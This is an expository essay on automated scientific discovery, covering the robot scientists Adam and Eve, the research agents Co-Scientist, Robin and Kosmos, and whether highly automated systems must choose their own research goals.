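Growth is indirect evidence that a gene makes an enzyme, so researchers checked some of Adam's conclusions by other means. They concentrated on an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied this enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes make it. Adam had proposed three genes and found evidence for all of them. The researchers purified the protein from each gene, measured whether it sped up the reaction, and bred strains that lacked two of the genes at once. They concluded that two of the genes make the enzyme and that the third probably does.

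This case also shows a limit of the three-gene calculation above, which assumed that only one gene could be right. If several genes encode the same enzyme, evidence for one should not automatically count against the others. Someone has to include that possibility in the hypotheses before the loop starts, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses already listed.

In its list of contributions, *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* credits Adam with the automated experimentation and named people with the AI software, the statistics, the hardware and the manual experiments. King conceived the idea and drafted the paper. The University of Cambridge adds that two biologists helped build the yeast model, designed the basic format of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had missed these genes. Adam had no part in answering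 that last question, arguably the most interesting one the results raised.

### Eve

King's group designed their next robot scientist, Eve, to look for drugs, especially for tropical diseases that attract little commercial research. Eve has three modes. In the first, it tests every compound in a collection, as pharmaceutical companies' screening robots do. In the second, it retests the promising compounds to rule out false positives. In the third, it learns from the results so far which features of a molecule are associated with activity against the disease, and uses this to choose the next compounds to test.

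Only the third mode is a closed loop. In the first, Eve's results don't affect which compound it tests next, so the work is Level 2 at most. A machine can therefore change level when someone switches its mode, as a car can during a trip.

In the third mode, Eve uses *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method that assumes similar molecules tend to behave similarly. For each untested compound, it predicts an activity and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose it predicts 60 for one compound, give or take 5, and 50 for another, give or take 25. The first is the safer choice, but the second could be much better, and testing it would provide more information. Eve has to balance *exploitation*, testing compounds like those that already work, with *exploration*, testing those whose activity is more uncertain. It picks a batch, measures it, updates the predictions and repeats.

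In *Robot scientists*, King, Peter and Courtney state that this selective method usually takes less time and uses fewer compounds than testing everything. Eve's discoveries are possible new uses for existing substances. Eve found that TNP-470, developed against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria. It also helped show that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of toothpaste, blocks an essential process in two malaria parasites. Each finding gave researchers a candidate treatment whose effects on people they had already studied, but a compound that works in a laboratory test can still fail in patients.

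### Is optimisation science?

Eve's third mode has the fixed goal of finding compounds with high activity. Critics could object that a machine that only increases a number people have chosen is doing engineering, even if it chooses its experiments cleverly. King largely agrees. He said in the Robohub interview that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science", and that most automated laboratories do the same.

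His 2026 survey uses this to distinguish two lines of descent, one from Adam to the "AI scientist" and the other from Eve to the *self-driving laboratory*. Adam began with explicit, competing hypotheses, while Eve searched a space of possible compounds. A self-driving laboratory's software uses earlier results to choose each experiment, usually to optimise a fixed objective, and may never state or test a hypothesis.

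The home baker from the discovery cycle could take either approach. She might leave dough in every room of the house and keep using the room that gives the tallest loaf. Or she could test whether the yeast is stale by putting it in warm water with sugar. The first approach gets her better bread this winter, while with the second she learns why her bread rises poorly, which would still help if she moved house.

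The two aims also favour different experiments. Someone who only wants an active compound has little reason to test one that will almost certainly do nothing. But if two theories of how the drug works disagree about that compound, testing it could settle which is right. An optimiser might still test it, but only if the result seemed likely to lead to a better compound later.

The line is less clear in practice. Adam's predecessor also optimised something, the expected cost of finding the right hypothesis, and Eve's predictions are hypotheses of a kind. In *Automating Science*, King, Schuler Costa and colleagues describe Eve as forming them by *induction*, inferring a general rule from cases, whereas Adam inferred particular facts. Eve's rule links a molecule's structure to its activity, and tests on the next batch of compounds can prove it wrong. *DeepScientist* (2025), which presents an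 automated system for AI research, even treats discovery itself as an optimisation problem, but it distinguishes its aim from that of programs that improve code by trial and error within known methods.

What a system has learned by the end is a better test than whether it optimises. Adam's loop produces a statement about yeast that other biologists can use for purposes Adam's designers never considered. A laboratory that tunes a reaction may produce only a recipe for that reaction in that equipment. Eve falls in between. It produces a list of compounds and a model of why they work, but the model may be hard to interpret and may apply only to similar molecules.

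The six-level scale does not separate systems that seek understanding from systems that optimise. Kramer and colleagues write that the goal of discovery is understanding and not optimisation, but their list of Level 3 systems includes both Eve and a "self-optimizing reactor". Requiring the full cycle to include an explicit hypothesis would exclude the reactor, but it would also remove many of the laboratories now on the list. If the boundary depends on who chooses the next experiment, the reactor belongs at Level 3, but its level does not show what kind of knowledge it produces.

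Explicit hypotheses do not satisfy every critic. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to tell it to do. One could say the same of Adam, since its designers fixed the form of every possible answer in advance. *Automating Science* replies that the designers did not know which answers were true, and that Adam found out by observing real yeast. But it concedes that the objection has force, because neither Adam nor Eve looked for its own scientific problems.

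## When does a system work in more than one scientific domain?

Adam and Eve each worked in one restricted domain, which is enough for Level 3. For Level 4, Kramer and colleagues require closed loops in "multiple scientific domains", but they do not define a domain. Eve searched for drugs against several tropical diseases, so it had the breadth of Level 4 a decade ago if each disease counts as a domain, but not if drug screening is a single domain.

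### What bounds a domain

Adam's domain was limited in five ways. Adam accepted only questions about which gene codes for a given enzyme. Its *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses it could consider, contained only links between genes and enzymes. Its instruments could only grow yeast and measure the growth, and its only materials were the strains and nutrients in its stores. It could check a hypothesis only by comparing growth curves.

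A closed loop can run only on problems that fall within all five limits. If engineers had given Adam thousands of new hypotheses about yeast, it could have tested only those that predicted an effect on growth. Adding a microscope would have helped only if Adam's logic could express what the microscope showed. King argues more generally that scientists can discover only what their language can represent.

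The way results are checked also limits which fields a system can work in, though this is easy to overlook. *AutoResearch AI*, a 2026 survey of research automation, concludes that high autonomy is more credible in fields where a computer can run and verify the product quickly than in those where claims depend on physical experiments or delayed results, or where ethical limits apply. Testing a program can take seconds, while a trial of an eye drug may take years. A system that moves between such fields needs a new way to judge success as well as new knowledge.

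Given these limits, a working definition is that two problems belong to different domains if they need different kinds of hypothesis, instruments and checks. By this standard, Eve worked in one domain, because it tested compounds against each disease in much the same way.

A car's operational design domain also combines several limits, such as road type, speed and weather, but the task stays the same throughout. A car that leaves the motorway for a village still has to steer, brake and watch for obstacles, but a system that moves from yeast genetics to battery chemistry has to do different work and look for different evidence.

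The edge of the domain is clearer for cars too. Engineers set it in advance, and a car at SAE Level 4 has to stop safely when it gets there. King wants AI scientists to recognise when a problem lies outside their validated domain and to ask for help. This is difficult for a language model, which can write a plausible answer about almost any field.

The SAE driving levels have no equivalent of "multiple domains", because they go straight from limited conditions at Level 4 to all conditions at Level 5. King's 2026 survey recommends reporting breadth and autonomy separately, and the fourth level of his newer scale requires only one broad, human-defined domain.

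### Rebuilding, switching and joining

People may call a system general because engineers can rebuild its design for each field. Eve's cycle of predicting, selecting and testing is general in this way, and King lists later laboratories that apply it to catalysts, materials, chemical reactions and proteins. Each laboratory has its own equipment and objective, so one that makes catalysts cannot run a protein project without changes.

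A stronger claim is that one system can switch fields without being rebuilt. This fits the wording of Level 4 best, since the table describes what a single system can do. To show this, developers would have to test the same version of the system on problems from unrelated fields, have it run the whole cycle on each, and report its errors for each field.

A different claim is that one investigation can combine several fields. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, give the example of CRISPR gene editing. King describes a case from 1986, when Don Swanson connected separate groups of papers on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome.

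A system that combines fields cannot necessarily switch between them. It could use genetics, chemistry and medicine in every project and still only search for drugs. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes large-scale synthesis across distant fields as a future prospect, beyond the systems it surveys.

### Hypotheses from a tournament

The main candidates for switching fields are *research agents*, systems built on a language model that plan and carry out many steps of research with software tools. Google's Co-Scientist concentrates on the hypothesis step. A user describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor program divides the work among six specialised agents, all based on Google's Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes their roles:

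1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses based on scientific literature and data.
2. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to keep the search varied.
3. A reflection agent criticises them, as a peer reviewer would.
4. A ranking agent compares them in pairs, partly through simulated debates.
5. An evolution agent combines and refines the leading hypotheses.
6. A meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal.

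The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. In the standard version, if two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected chance that the first one wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time, and its rating would fall more after a loss than it would rise after a win. A high rating shows that a hypothesis tends to win comparisons judged by a language model. Co-Scientist also checks its ideas against published papers and databases of proteins and drug-like compounds, but experiments are still needed to find out whether a new idea is true.

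Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that in vitro tests (outside the body) confirmed the proposal. R&D World reports that laboratory experiments also confirmed the targets it suggested for treating liver fibrosis (scarring). In another study, Co-Scientist worked on explaining a mechanism of antimicrobial resistance.

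Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, point out that experts guided and prioritised the leukaemia tests and that the software carried out none of them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore recommends claiming only that the system generated candidates which received in vitro support under expert guidance. These three validations are also all in biomedicine. They show that Co-Scientist can move between diseases, but they are weak evidence that it works equally well in physics or geology.

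### When people do the bench work

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the discovery cycle than Co-Scientist because it also analyses experimental results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms of the disease, with a laboratory test for each. A language model compared these proposals in pairs. The winning proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris.

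Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in a second tournament. The researchers tested five of the top-ranked drugs. One of them, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called rho kinase and made the cells engulf more material. Robin suggested measuring how the drug changed gene activity. The results showed a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene whose protein moves fats out of cells.

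In the next round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Robin's analysis program, Finch, found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysts can reasonably differ over which cells to include, and that these choices may affect the conclusion. Finch can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but this would not reveal an error that all the runs share.

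Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. The preprint's figures confirm the direction of ripasudil's effect but not its size. Ghareeb (2026), an announcement also titled *Robin*, reports that the version *Nature* published in May 2026 adds laboratory evidence, including tests on primary human retinal cells. Any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

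Robin's results influenced its next hypotheses, but people made too many of the decisions for this to be a strong argument that it ran a closed loop. The argument would be strong if they had only followed exact instructions and returned the data, much like the technician who moved trays for the robot scientist of 2004. Robin produced experimental outlines, which people had to turn into usable protocols. People also selected the candidates to test, uploaded the data and specified the type of analysis. They replaced the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to engulf, fragments of light-sensitive cells, with fluorescent beads that were easier to obtain.

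Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure. *Operational closure* means that the experiment performed matches the one intended. *Epistemic closure* means that the result changes a belief or the choice of the next experiment. *Evidential closure* means that the record of the work supports the claim. Robin largely achieved epistemic closure, since the first results led to new drug proposals. Operational closure depended on people, who changed the experiment, and the disagreement over ripasudil left a gap in the evidence.

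On the six-level scale, the loop would remain incomplete even if people had made no decisions, because they still carried out the work. This is like a person steering the driverless car around the double-parked vehicle while the software only gives advice.

The published description of Robin has become more cautious about how much the system automates. The 2025 preprint described it as the first system to fully automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The abstract of the *Nature* version, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), limits the claim to hypothesis generation and data analysis, and states that no system has yet automated every stage of discovery in experimental biology.

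### Many fields, one kind of evidence

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, is a better test of switching fields. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset, and it works for up to 12 hours. Kosmos runs many copies of two general-purpose agents, one for analysing data and one for searching the literature. It records their findings in an organised, shared summary called a *world model*, which it uses to choose up to ten tasks for the next cycle. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

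Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report seven findings:

| Field | Finding | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Cooled mouse brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Researchers had reached the same result but not yet published it |
| Materials science | Humidity during heating strongly affects the performance of perovskite solar cells | It matched a preprint, and researchers confirmed an additional pattern |
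| Brain wiring | The number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones | It matched a preprint |
| Heart genetics | High blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | A human analysis of the same data agreed |
| Diabetes genetics | A protective genetic variant may act through the gene *SSR1* | Other datasets gave indirect support |
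| Proteins in Alzheimer's disease | Proteins in the material around neurons decline after the protein tau accumulates | A separate dataset showed a similar decline |
| Gene activity in ageing | Vulnerable neurons lose enzymes that may keep an "eat me" signal hidden from immune cells | Independent mouse and human datasets showed similar patterns |

Mitchener and colleagues conclude that Kosmos can "operate in any domain". The findings in the table cover a wide range of subjects, although six of the seven concern biology or medicine. The evidence is less varied, because in each case people supplied a prepared dataset and Kosmos looked for patterns and explanations. Kosmos can handle only about 5 gigabytes of data and does poorly with raw images or raw genetic sequences. In the heart study, the scientists also told it which statistical software to use.

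Experts checked the accuracy of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them correct. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% for claims from the literature (23 of 28), and 57.9% for *synthesis* (11 of 19), which means interpreting the combined evidence. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Three reports are also too few to show whether accuracy holds up across all the fields.

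Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, so about five would be wrong at the overall error rate. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In the heart study, its main result agreed closely with the human analysis, but the mechanism it proposed involved a binding site that did not match those predicted in current databases. Kosmos links every statement to a paper or code, which makes such mistakes easier to trace, but experts still have to find them.

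Kosmos's loop does not include collecting new data, which limited the study of cooled brains. Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling old building blocks rather than making new ones. The dataset recorded the quantity of each chemical at one moment, but settling the question required measurements of how fast the chemicals were being converted. A robot scientist with suitable equipment could have made these measurements next. Kosmos could neither make them nor ask a scientist for more data during the run. BACON, a far simpler program, could at least request missing observations from its user.

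Kosmos therefore uses its results to choose its next analysis, but it can't collect new measurements based on them. In some fields, analyzing existing data may be enough for a real test. Geneticists, for instance, can study cause and effect with existing data because people inherit genetic variants more or less at random. But a scientist must first choose and prepare the right data, since the 2025 version of Kosmos could not fetch public datasets by itself.

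According to Edison Scientific, the older Kosmos sent each task to an agent with a suitable set of handmade tools, while the 2026 version writes the code it needs. The newer version therefore takes less engineering work to apply to a new subject, but it still has no laboratory.

### Why reasoning spreads faster than experiments

Papers on yeast, batteries and eye disease are all text, so one language model can learn from all of them. It can also write hypotheses about each subject in ordinary language, whereas Adam's designers had to define the logical form of every hypothesis in advance. Adding a subject may require only a new prompt or a connection to another database.

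Experiments have no such common format. Each new field may need different instruments, samples, safety rules and methods for detecting faulty measurements. For example, an incubator used to grow yeast cannot make a solar cell. A system may therefore generate hypotheses for more problems than it can test. Robin generated hypotheses for macular degeneration and ten other diseases, but the preprint reports laboratory tests only for macular degeneration.

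A larger hypothesis space also contains more false hypotheses, so it requires more testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

A new version of Co-Scientist is the most direct attempt to extend a general agent into laboratories. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports tests in materials science, biology and computer science. In materials science, the researchers connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin layers from gases. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin metal compounds. The reactor produced a layered material with a structure similar to that of MXenes, but the researchers have yet to confirm how its atoms are arranged. Co-Scientist also adapted recipes for three semiconductors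 to the laboratory's equipment, and all three worked on the first attempt.

In biology, Co-Scientist predicted how engineered bacteria would spread under different chemical conditions, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. It did not choose successive experiments in this test. In computer science, where software can run the experiments, it found a better way to combine the steps of an AI system that answers health questions.

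This is stronger evidence of switching fields than the earlier biomedical studies, because the problems required different methods and checks. But the system did not run a fully automated cycle in all three fields. The materials work used semi-automated equipment, and the system did not choose a new experiment for the biology result. Schmidgall and colleagues describe the work as progress towards closed-loop systems.

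### How much of Level 4 these agents achieve

Kosmos and the extended Co-Scientist meet part of the breadth condition, because both can form hypotheses about questions from distant fields without being redesigned for each field. Robin has shown less breadth. Its published work consists of proposing treatments for diseases, although it combines ideas from several branches of biology to do so.

If a closed loop must include new experiments, none of the three systems has shown closed loops in more than one domain. Kosmos comes closest. In several fields, its analyses lead to further analyses without human help during a run, so it could be credited with several closed loops if analyzing existing data counts as a full cycle. But people choose and prepare the data, and Kosmos cannot collect more when a result is uncertain. Level 2 is therefore the better rating for its work in the natural sciences,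 as it is for Robin and the original Co-Scientist. The extended Co-Scientist may reach Level 3 in computer science, where it can run its own experiments, but Level 4 requires more than one such domain.

Users also supply the main objective for all three agents, which then choose smaller questions and tasks within it. Even if that counts as a limited ability to set goals, the missing experiments would keep the agents below Level 4. An agent would convincingly demonstrate the breadth condition if it ran automated laboratories for both yeast genetics and battery chemistry, and used each laboratory's results to choose that laboratory's next experiment.

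## Must a highly automated system set its own goals?

Besides breadth, Level 4 requires a system to have a "limited ability to set its own goals". Kramer and colleagues do not explain the phrase. On the weakest reading, choosing the next experiment counts as setting a small goal, so every closed-loop system qualifies, even Adam. The strongest reading would exclude every machine, because people build machines for their own purposes.

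### From the next experiment to the research programme

*Goal-setting* means choosing what to investigate and what counts as success, rather than how to reach a given goal. Research involves a series of choices, and the higher ones limit the lower ones. The table starts with the lowest.

| Choice | Example from yeast research | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Next experiment | Grow the strain without gene B on a certain nutrient | Which hypotheses are in doubt |
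| Hypothesis | Gene B makes the enzyme | The question |
| Sub-question | What switches gene B on? | The problem that the answer might help to solve |
| Measure of success | An explanation is good if it predicts growth in new conditions | What researchers want from an answer |
| Problem | How does yeast cope with a shortage of nutrients? | The aims of the research programme |
| Research programme | Study metabolism for ten years and leave ageing to others | Values, curiosity and money |

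Adam chose hypotheses and experiments, and its designers made the four higher choices. Kosmos also chooses sub-questions, since it uses early findings to decide on its next tasks, but its user supplies the objective. Choosing a sub-question is the lowest choice that counts as goal-setting, because it changes what the system investigates. It is also a borderline case, because the system answers the sub-question to reach a larger goal.

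Mistakes in higher-level choices, such as which topic to study, take longer to discover. An uninformative experiment wastes a few days, and its results make the mistake obvious, but a research programme on an unimportant topic can produce correct, publishable results for years.

The home baker can make the same mistake. She might find the place where her dough rises highest, then realise that she prefers dense bread, which she could not have learned by measuring more loaves.

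### Maximising a function and choosing one

A little notation makes the difference precise. Let *X* be the set of experiments that a self-driving laboratory can run, and let *f* be its objective function, which gives each experiment a score. The laboratory searches for the best experiment according to *f*:

*b*(*f*) = the *x* in *X* with the highest *f*(*x*)

Suppose *X* contains two recipes for the same compound.

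| Recipe | Yield | Waste per gram of product | Score if *f* is yield | Score if *f* is yield minus waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 g | 90 | 40 |
| B | 75% | 5 g | 75 | 70 |

A laboratory that maximises yield chooses recipe A, and further experiments only make it more certain of that choice. Measurements of yield contain no information about whether waste matters. To choose between the two objective functions, the laboratory needs a set *F* of candidate functions and a standard *V* for judging the results they lead to:

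*g* = the *f* in *F* with the highest *V*(*b*(*f*))

If *V* is profit, and recipe A earns $2 a gram while recipe B earns $5, the laboratory should adopt the function that subtracts waste. It has then chosen its own measure of success, but it did so using *V*, another objective function that somebody had to supply.

*Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) defines discovery as a task in which a system receives data, knowledge of the field, and a space of candidate categories, laws or models, and must find candidates that describe or explain the data. Under this definition, someone has already decided which data need explaining before discovery begins. Langley also imagines a more open-ended task, in which an undersea robot explores deep trenches, sorts unfamiliar rocks and organisms into categories, and looks for laws about them. The robot would have to work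 out what there was to explain, although people would still choose the trench.

It might seem that science already has an objective function of its own. According to King and Zenil's OECD essay, the fundamental goal of science is to build models that predict what will happen in the real world, so an AI system can try to improve its predictions of experiments. However, no system can study everything at once, and it needs weights to compare progress on different topics:

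Total value = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + …

Here *a* is the improvement in accuracy on a topic and *w* is the importance of that topic. Suppose a month's work could improve predictions about yeast by 10 points or predictions about a malaria parasite by 2. With equal weights, the system should study yeast. If malaria matters ten times as much, the scores are 10 and 20, and the system should study malaria. Past experiments can help the system estimate *a*, but they do not determine *w*.

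### Autonomy over means and over goals

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) drew a similar distinction for artificial agents in general, between *executive autonomy*, which concerns the means to a goal, and *motivational autonomy*, which concerns the goals themselves. He also treated autonomy as a relation, so a full description has to include whom a system is autonomous from and in what respect. Adam was autonomous from its technicians in choosing hypotheses but depended on its designers for the question. In slides from a later lecture, Castelfranchi (2011) described having one's own goals as the complete form of autonomy.

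Most self-driving laboratories have only executive autonomy. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* includes a "user-defined goal" in its definition of these laboratories. In enzyme engineering, experts still choose the objective, the test, the threshold for a good result and the biological constraints before the loop begins, according to *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*. That review attributes the remaining lack of autonomy mainly to limited reasoning, since the robots have improved substantially.

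Some researchers give a high level to systems that don't set their own goals. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes a laboratory that maps the conditions under which molecules gather into droplets. People define the range of conditions, and the laboratory prepares samples, photographs them and selects the next ones. The paper rates it at Level 4 on a different scale, made for self-driving laboratories. It fits Level 3 on the six-level scale.

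A system can also fall between having no goals of its own and choosing them freely. Institutional Robotics' *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of work by Conte and Castelfranchi, requires an autonomous agent to generate new goals as means to its existing ones. A robot scientist could meet this condition even if people assigned its main problem, as long as it worked out its own new questions. This is a reasonable interpretation of a "limited" ability to set goals.

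### Why goal-setting might mark high automation

Kramer and colleagues give no argument for putting breadth and goal-setting at the same level, but the two are connected. A laboratory that studies only yeast growth can use one objective function, but one that also studies batteries has to divide its time and money between the two fields, and no common unit relates faster growth to longer battery life. Someone has to decide how much each is worth. A user could do so in advance with a timetable or a budget, so breadth makes goal-setting useful but not necessary.

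Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, use goal-setting to define the highest of four categories for chemistry and materials laboratories:

1. In a *piecewise* system, a person carries data from the equipment to the algorithm and instructions back again.
2. In a *semi-closed-loop* system, the algorithm and the equipment communicate directly, but a person still does some steps, such as taking measurements or resetting the apparatus.
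3. A *closed-loop* system runs, resets, measures, analyses and selects experiments without a person.
4. A *self-motivated* system also defines and pursues new scientific objectives without direction from its user.

The top category follows naturally from the other three, because once nobody has to handle the equipment or the data, the main human contribution left is setting the objective. Volk and Abolhasani knew of no self-motivated system in 2024, and they thought such a system would completely replace human-guided discovery. Their category is therefore closer to Level 5 than to Level 4. It supports a boundary based on goal-setting but doesn't show where that boundary belongs on the six-level scale.

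A different argument concerns the supply of research questions. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, divide research into small cycles and a much larger one. A small cycle tests hypotheses about a well-defined question, which makes it easier to automate. The large cycle is the social and historical process of a whole scientific community. It is driven by human curiosity and human problems, and it provides the questions for the small cycles. A machine that automates only a small cycle eventually runs out of questions, as Adam would have done once every yeast enzyme had a known gene. On this account, automated research would need to find new questions to continue without people, which is a good reason to include that ability in a scale of automation.

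Psychologists have also found evidence that finding problems is a skill in its own right. *The Creative Vision* (1976), by Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, describes a study of 31 art students in Chicago. Each student chose from 27 objects, arranged a still life and drew it. Some settled on an arrangement quickly, while others handled many objects and examined them closely before deciding what to draw. Art critics who did not know how the students had worked tended to judge the second group's drawings more original. About seven years later, the students who had explored more were also more likely to have succeeded as artists.

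The study was small and concerned art, and exploring the objects may have reflected motivation as much as it caused originality. Still, it suggests that being able to complete an assigned task is poor evidence of being able to find a good one. King makes a similar distinction for science, writing that people are still better at identifying questions that are important, "rather than merely tractable". A system that ranks questions by how much it can learn per dollar will rank the tractable ones higher unless its objective function also includes importance.

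### The passenger's destination

One objection to requiring a system to set its own goals comes from the levels of driving automation. A car at SAE Level 5 counts as fully automated even though its passenger chooses the destination. By analogy, a laboratory that could answer any question a scientist gave it would be fully automated, even if it never came up with a question itself.

The analogy with driving depends on what counts as the task. Choosing a research question is the first step of the discovery cycle, whereas a passenger can choose a destination without doing any driving. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the researcher to a driver who steers the laboratory towards an intended goal. In that comparison, the researcher both chooses the goal and steers, and automating the laboratory replaces only the steering.

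Passengers can also usually name their destination and recognise it when they arrive. But a biologist who asks why cells age may not know what a satisfactory answer would look like, and may change the question several times as she works. If a machine needs her to supply each new question, she is still directing much of the research.

The objection still has merit at Level 4. "High" automation doesn't have to cover everything people contribute, and a machine that could investigate any assigned question in several sciences would deserve a high rating. The objection fails at Level 5, where the definition covers all aspects of science, including choosing the question. A scale that covered only laboratory work could leave that choice to people even at its top level.

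### Whose goal is it?

Another objection is that a machine's goals always come from outside it. It investigates what switches gene B on because that may explain how yeast copes with hunger, and it studies hunger because its owner wants to understand metabolism. Similarly, in the formula for choosing an objective function, a machine can use *V* to choose *f*, and it could choose *V* by some still higher standard, but its highest standard must come from its design, its training or its instructions. Kitano writes that even if an institution lets an AI scientist run freely, complete autonomy may be impossible, because the owner's intentions will influence how it runs.

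If a system's "own" goals must be free of anyone else's influence, then human scientists don't set their own goals either, because teachers, employers and funding agencies influence which problems they choose. This is a good argument against taking the words "its own" literally. According to Castelfranchi's slides, an agent may have goals from birth or by design, learn them, or adopt them from someone else through an order or a norm. Most human research goals probably combine several of these origins.

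Instructions differ in how much they leave a machine to decide. A machine told to "test whether gene B makes this enzyme" chooses only the experiments. One told to "find the gene for this enzyme" also chooses the hypotheses, and one told to "explain how yeast survives hunger" also chooses the sub-questions and perhaps the measure of success. One can estimate the difference by counting the distinct research plans that would satisfy each instruction, or the decisions a human assistant would have to make in the machine's place.

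Kitano describes an intermediate stage of this kind, in which people say what to investigate and the AI scientist works out how. His example of a difficult but manageable instruction is to find procedures that turn one type of body cell into another. The system would choose which cells to start from, which to produce, and which treatments to try. He considers "cure cancer" too abstract an instruction, at least for early AI scientists.

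Goal-setting is therefore a matter of degree, but so is the width of a domain, and a scale can include both. Anyone drawing a boundary between levels does need to specify how much goal-setting it requires, and the word "limited" is too vague for that.

### Is finding a problem a kind of problem-solving?

Herbert Simon, who helped develop BACON, rejected the idea that finding problems requires a special ability. Kitano cites Simon's essay *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1989) for the view that scientists set themselves problems and then solve them. Kramer and colleagues report that Simon and his collaborators extended this view in their book on BACON to the search for new problems, representations and measuring devices.

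In a simple model of how a machine might search for problems, the machine lists candidates and estimates the probability *q* of solving each, the value *v* of a solution and the cost *c* of the attempt. It then chooses the problem with the highest *q* × *v* − *c*. An easy problem with *q* = 0.5, *v* = 10 and *c* = 2 scores 3. A hard one with *q* = 0.05, *v* = 200 and *c* = 4 scores 6, so the machine chooses the hard one.

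Kitano supports the problem-solving view with two cases from the history of science. Shinya Yamanaka had a clear goal of returning mature cells to a state resembling that of embryonic stem cells. He searched gene data for candidates, then used experiments to narrow them down to four factors. The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity began with a mistake. A visiting researcher in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of one chemical, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa improved the film and later worked out with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger how to make it conduct. Kitano interprets the accident as a random step outside the normal range of a search.

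The second case is less favourable to Simon than the first. A machine that had to maximise the yield of the usual powder would have recorded a failed run. Shirakawa had to recognise that the film was interesting and, in effect, replace one objective with another. Engineers could program a machine to pursue surprising results, but most laboratory accidents are surprising and worthless, so the machine would still need to judge which surprises mattered.

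Csikszentmihalyi made a related objection in a 1988 exchange with Simon in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. His reply, *Solving a problem is not finding one*, argued that programs such as BACON worked on problems that people had already found. This is a fair description of BACON, which did not have to decide that planetary motion was worth studying. But Simon's claim was about the kind of process involved, and the example of BACON does not show that no program could search for problems.

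A more serious difficulty for Simon is *v*, the value of solving a problem. If *v* for the hard problem is 100 instead of 200, its score falls from 6 to 1, and the easy problem becomes the better choice. In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) point out that novelty and impact are partly subjective, and that some scientific goals are hard to turn into a well-defined objective. Scientists also choose questions based on scattered and sometimes unreliable information, including colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements.

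Simon's argument does remove one reason for the boundary, the belief that solving problems is mechanical and finding them is not. But even if both are searches, they can need different information and different standards. Success at one therefore does not establish success at the other, and a scale can reasonably record them separately.

### Testing everything instead

Kitano has a more radical answer to the demand that machines find good questions. Human scientists, he argues, usually take a *value-driven* approach, trying to make discoveries that will matter. An *exploration-driven* machine would instead generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whatever their apparent importance, in the expectation that some would lead to major discoveries. If it covered enough of the hypothesis space, it would answer the important questions along with the rest, and nobody would need to identify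 them in advance.

He anticipates the objection that asking the right question matters more than brute force. He notes that researchers once thought brute force could not work for chess either, but massive computing and machine learning eventually succeeded at chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without records of human games, beat the earlier AlphaGo, which had started from such records. Human judgement about where to look may likewise confine scientists to a small part of the hypothesis space.

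The value-driven approach also suffers from what Kitano calls the *horizon problem*, which arises when a major discovery can be reached only through several minor ones. Suppose a laboratory can run only three experiments. One line of research would produce results worth 5, 4 and 3, while another would produce results worth 1, 1 and 100. A scientist who always pursues the most promising next result would choose the first line, because its first result is worth more, and would end with a total of 12 instead of 102.

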